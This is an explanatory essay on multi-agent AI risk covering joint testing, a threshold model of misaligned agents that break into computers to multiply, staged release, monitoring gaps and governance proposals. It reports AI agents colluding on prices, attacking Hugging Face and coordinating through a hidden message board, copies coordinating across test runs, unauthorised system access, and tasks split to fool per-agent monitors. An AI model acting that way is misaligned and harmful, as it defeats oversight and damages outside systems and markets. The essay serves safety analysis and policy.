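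That run was designed to demonstrate teamwork under safety controls, not to find aggregate risks. All the agents had the same goal and worked for one organisation. To study the parts shortage, a developer would have to give each agent a different employer and connect them all to factories with limited capacity. The run does suggest that the number of agents need not be the main difficulty.

### What a joint test still leaves out

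Anthropic expects the agents that firms deploy to vary more than copies of one model in a laboratory, because the deployed agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. A developer can't run copies of a competitor's unreleased model, so two new models from different companies may first interact after release.

However, testers can rent access to closed models that are already on the market and test rivals together. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a contest in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran simulated businesses against OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Only Fable 5 started price collusion. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though twelve runs per model are too few to be confident of the difference.

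A harder problem is that firms choose their agents' instructions, tools and connections after release. A developer could guess at a range of instructions, or copy the Bank of England and invite customers to bring agents they had already set up. Manufacturers might not want to reveal their purchasing rules to the developer, but a regulator or trade association could collect them in confidence.

People will also adapt to the agents, so the Lucas critique applies here too. A joint test must therefore be repeated, and the Bank of England plans to update its findings periodically for much the same reason.

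Pierucci and colleagues propose a procedure that would at least expose some of these gaps. Researchers choose a collective failure, such as collusion, and write down the local conditions they think would produce it. They run agents under those conditions, then vary the conditions to find where the failure begins. They then try remedies in the same environment and compare the results with data from deployed systems. This last step is the weak point, because the simulations are hard to validate. For example, a simulated shortage may look convincing even if the amount of spare capacity in it is wrong.

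### A threshold that small tests miss

Results from a small group may also not hold for a large one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, illustrate this with a model of misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each period the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for instance because someone shuts them down. The agents also make one joint attempt to add members. If it succeeds, they add an average of *κ* new agents for each existing one.

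With *N* agents and a probability *p*(*N*) that the attempt succeeds, the expected change in one period is

*N* × (*κp*(*N*) − *μ*).

The population grows if *p*(*N*) is above *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is below. When agents work separately, their chance of success does not depend on *N*, so a population of a thousand shrinks or grows at the same rate as a population of ten. But when agents divide the work and share discoveries, larger groups succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

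*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*),

where *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ agents and *β* measures the gain from collaboration. Growth then begins at

*N*_crit = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*))^(1/*β*).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to grow in number, and *β* is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, but agents of the same kind would multiply if about 463 of them started together. Ecologists have long known of similar thresholds in animals that survive better in groups. The purchasing agents also have a threshold, because *g* rises with the number of firms and the delay keeps growing once *g* reaches 2.

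The threshold is very sensitive to *β*. Doubling *β* would lower the threshold from 463 to about 86, and halving *β* would raise it to about 13,400. These cases are hard to distinguish with a small test. With 32 agents, the success rate would be 12.2% at the original *β* and 11.1% at half that value, and a tester would need several thousand attempts to distinguish them reliably. With 256 agents, still below the threshold of 463, the rates would be about 18% and 14%, and a few hundred attempts would be enough.

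This supports Crawley and Tanaka's main proposal, population pacing. Developers would enlarge the population of agents step by step in a controlled environment, measure how its abilities grow, and estimate the threshold before reaching it. They would have to repeat this for every new generation of models, because the threshold is lower for more capable agents.

The model's assumptions are simple, and some may be wrong. It assumes a constant loss rate, although a larger population might attract more attention from defenders. It also assumes that there are always more computers to break into and that agents can keep sharing work efficiently as their numbers grow. Crawley and Tanaka argue that nobody has the measurements to rule out that an existing population is near a threshold, though they do not claim that any is. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics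 problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

Large groups can also cause more ordinary problems. Martin's team first ran groups of agents on a shared machine. With about 100 agents, the team had to stop or restart more than half the runs because they used up the memory, disk space or processing power. The team later gave each agent a separate machine.

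### What developers and regulators do now

Joint tests are still rare in developers' published safety reports. Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that system cards contained only two kinds: the business contest that Andon Labs runs and a set of basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The September card for Fable 5.1 and the card for GPT-6 Astra also include the multi-agent tests described earlier. A capability test can show that a team of agents writes good software, but it reveals little about how a thousand customers' agents would affect a supply chain.

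Some tests have also involved several agents by accident. In an incident that OpenAI has since investigated, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but they set up a hidden message board and shared ways to break in. One agent cited the others' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers influenced them. The UK's AI Security Institute also found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. A tester who overlooks such contact will attribute a group's behaviour to a single agent.

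The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes all three duties but mentions no requirement for companies to test their systems together. Each duty concerns a developer's own model, which the developer could evaluate or attack with no other AI system present.

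Responsibility for a joint test depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

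A manufacturer with twenty agents in its own warehouse could already test them together. If a thousand manufacturers bought parts through one online marketplace, its operator could require a joint test for entry. But if their agents contacted factories directly over the internet, no participant would have the authority to organise a test or make the others act on the result. The framework describes such gaps for policymakers but does not recommend how to fill them. It also lists methods for evaluating groups of agents as still missing.

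### Releasing in stages

A developer could avoid some of the difficulties of simulation by releasing a model gradually and monitoring it. Ten firms might use the purchasing agent at first, then a hundred, then a thousand. The firms' instructions and the factories would be real, so the developer could also learn about the factories' spare capacity.

The danger is that serious delays would appear only late. If *g* is 0.02 with ten firms and rises in proportion to their number, the total delay after the factory fire would be about 4.0 days with ten firms and 4.4 with a hundred. It would reach 8 days with five hundred and 40 with nine hundred. Testers who waited for a serious delay would see no reason to stop at a hundred firms, but they could estimate *g* and calculate where to stop if they recorded how deliveries responded to each change in orders. Staged release therefore works much better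 when testers measure these responses than when they wait for complaints, though they still need some disturbance to produce a response.

Monitoring may also be slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, dating from January, and Anthropic did not discover the omission until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic held all these records itself, but the records of a thousand purchasing agents could be spread across a thousand firms.

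Even complete records can mislead a monitor that reads them one agent at a time. Anderson describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The parts shortage would affect the monitor in a similar way, though nobody would be hiding anything. Each agent's log would show a sensible order for extra stock. The monitor would have to add up the orders and compare them with the factories' capacity.

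### A macroprudential supervisor for AI

Mehta argues that AI governance has the same gap that bank supervision had before 2008, because it concentrates on individual models and decisions to release them. In the first part of Mehta's two-part proposal, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a public coordinator, who would pass each report to a group of experts with a response already prepared. This would help with shared faults, since a jailbreak found at one company may work on similar models elsewhere before those companies find it in their own reviews.

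The second part sets safeguards according to three scores. The main one, effective compute-at-risk, is

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

Here *C* is the effective computation used to train the model, *A* is how independently it can act, and *R* is how widely it can affect other systems and users. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with the industry's most autonomous systems at the top of the *A* scale and its most widely deployed systems at the top of the *R* scale. If *R* grows from 0.1 to 0.8 while *A* stays at 0.5, the score becomes eight times as large with no change in the model itself.

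Another score counts hours of adversarial testing and gives more weight to independent testers with deep access. Mehta suggests, as a placeholder, that an hour with access to only the model's answers should count one-fifth as much as an hour with full access to its internals. The third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Weak results would lead to more audits, slower deployment or tighter limits on tools. The requirements would also tighten when capabilities rose quickly across the industry, much as bank capital rules can tighten during a lending boom.

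If a supervisor applied the scheme to the purchasing agents, *R* would rise because many firms depended on one model. That is useful information about shared faults, but none of the scores measures a response function, or whether the agents' orders would exceed the factories' capacity. The agent could also do well on the third score, because a thousand copies that faithfully follow their ordering policy are very consistent. To foresee the shortage, the supervisor would need to add a measure of how agents respond to delays.

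Mehta's proposal would at first cover only systems that AI companies use internally, so it would exclude the purchasing agents. Mehta chose internal systems because they are often the most capable versions and among the least regulated, and treats extending the proposal to products as a natural second stage. The American version would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the agencies Mehta suggests has the power to require incident reports.

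The comparison with bank capital is also imperfect. Capital absorbs losses after they happen, so a bank that loses money on its loans can still pay its depositors. An extra audit may make a faulty purchasing model less likely, but it does not supply parts once the shortage has begun. Nagaraj and Lee likewise say that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. For the manufacturers, the closest thing would be spare stock or factory capacity, which Mehta's scores do not cover.

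### When harm cannot be undone

Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic about control after deployment. Besides the results on shared faults and feedback, they derive one about irreversible harm, concluding that monitoring and intervention cannot reduce the chance that it eventually occurs. Only measures taken in advance can reduce that chance, either by limiting dependence on any single model or by removing an agent's ability to cause the harm.

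If irreversible events occur at a constant rate of *h* a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*). At a rate of 1% a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5%, and halving the rate lowers it to 4.9%. Monitoring that leaves *h* unchanged does not lower this chance, even if it records every event.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The second, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, is in effect that run-time controls do not affect how often agents commit such actions. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the disagreement is about whether they hold.

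These assumptions are plausible for an agent that can send a final payment in a fraction of a second with nobody checking. They are less plausible for the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. In that run, as Martin describes it, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect. If a similar check can stop a payment or the deletion of a backup, then review can intercept the action, and the first assumption fails.

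Nagaraj and Lee could answer that a check before the action is a form of prevention. That answer would keep the claim defensible but make it less radical, because many people who favour monitoring already want such checks. It would also leave the problem of shared faults unsolved. If a thousand firms use the same checking model, an action that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest.

Limiting what an agent can do is also more reliable than limiting dependence on one model, because it works whatever model the agent runs on. Using models from different suppliers helps little when those models share errors or respond to delays in the same way. Requiring a person's approval before a purchasing agent orders more than a tenth above its usual amount limits how much the agent can add to a shortage. However, a firm that genuinely needs more parts then has to wait for someone to approve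 the order.

Firms may be reluctant to accept that tradeoff. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of attacks that spread between agents, each firm invests too little in prevention because much of the benefit goes to others, which they see as an argument for regulation. Their parameters are illustrative, however, so a regulator cannot use the model to determine how strict the limits should be or how much of the total risk is irreversible. Most of the damage from a parts shortage could eventually be repaired, and monitoring could still shorten the shortage.

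The result also concerns controls that operate after deployment. It is not a reason to abandon testing before deployment, because a test lowers *h* if it leads a developer to remove a dangerous ability. A joint test could lower *h* in the same way when only a group of agents has the ability.
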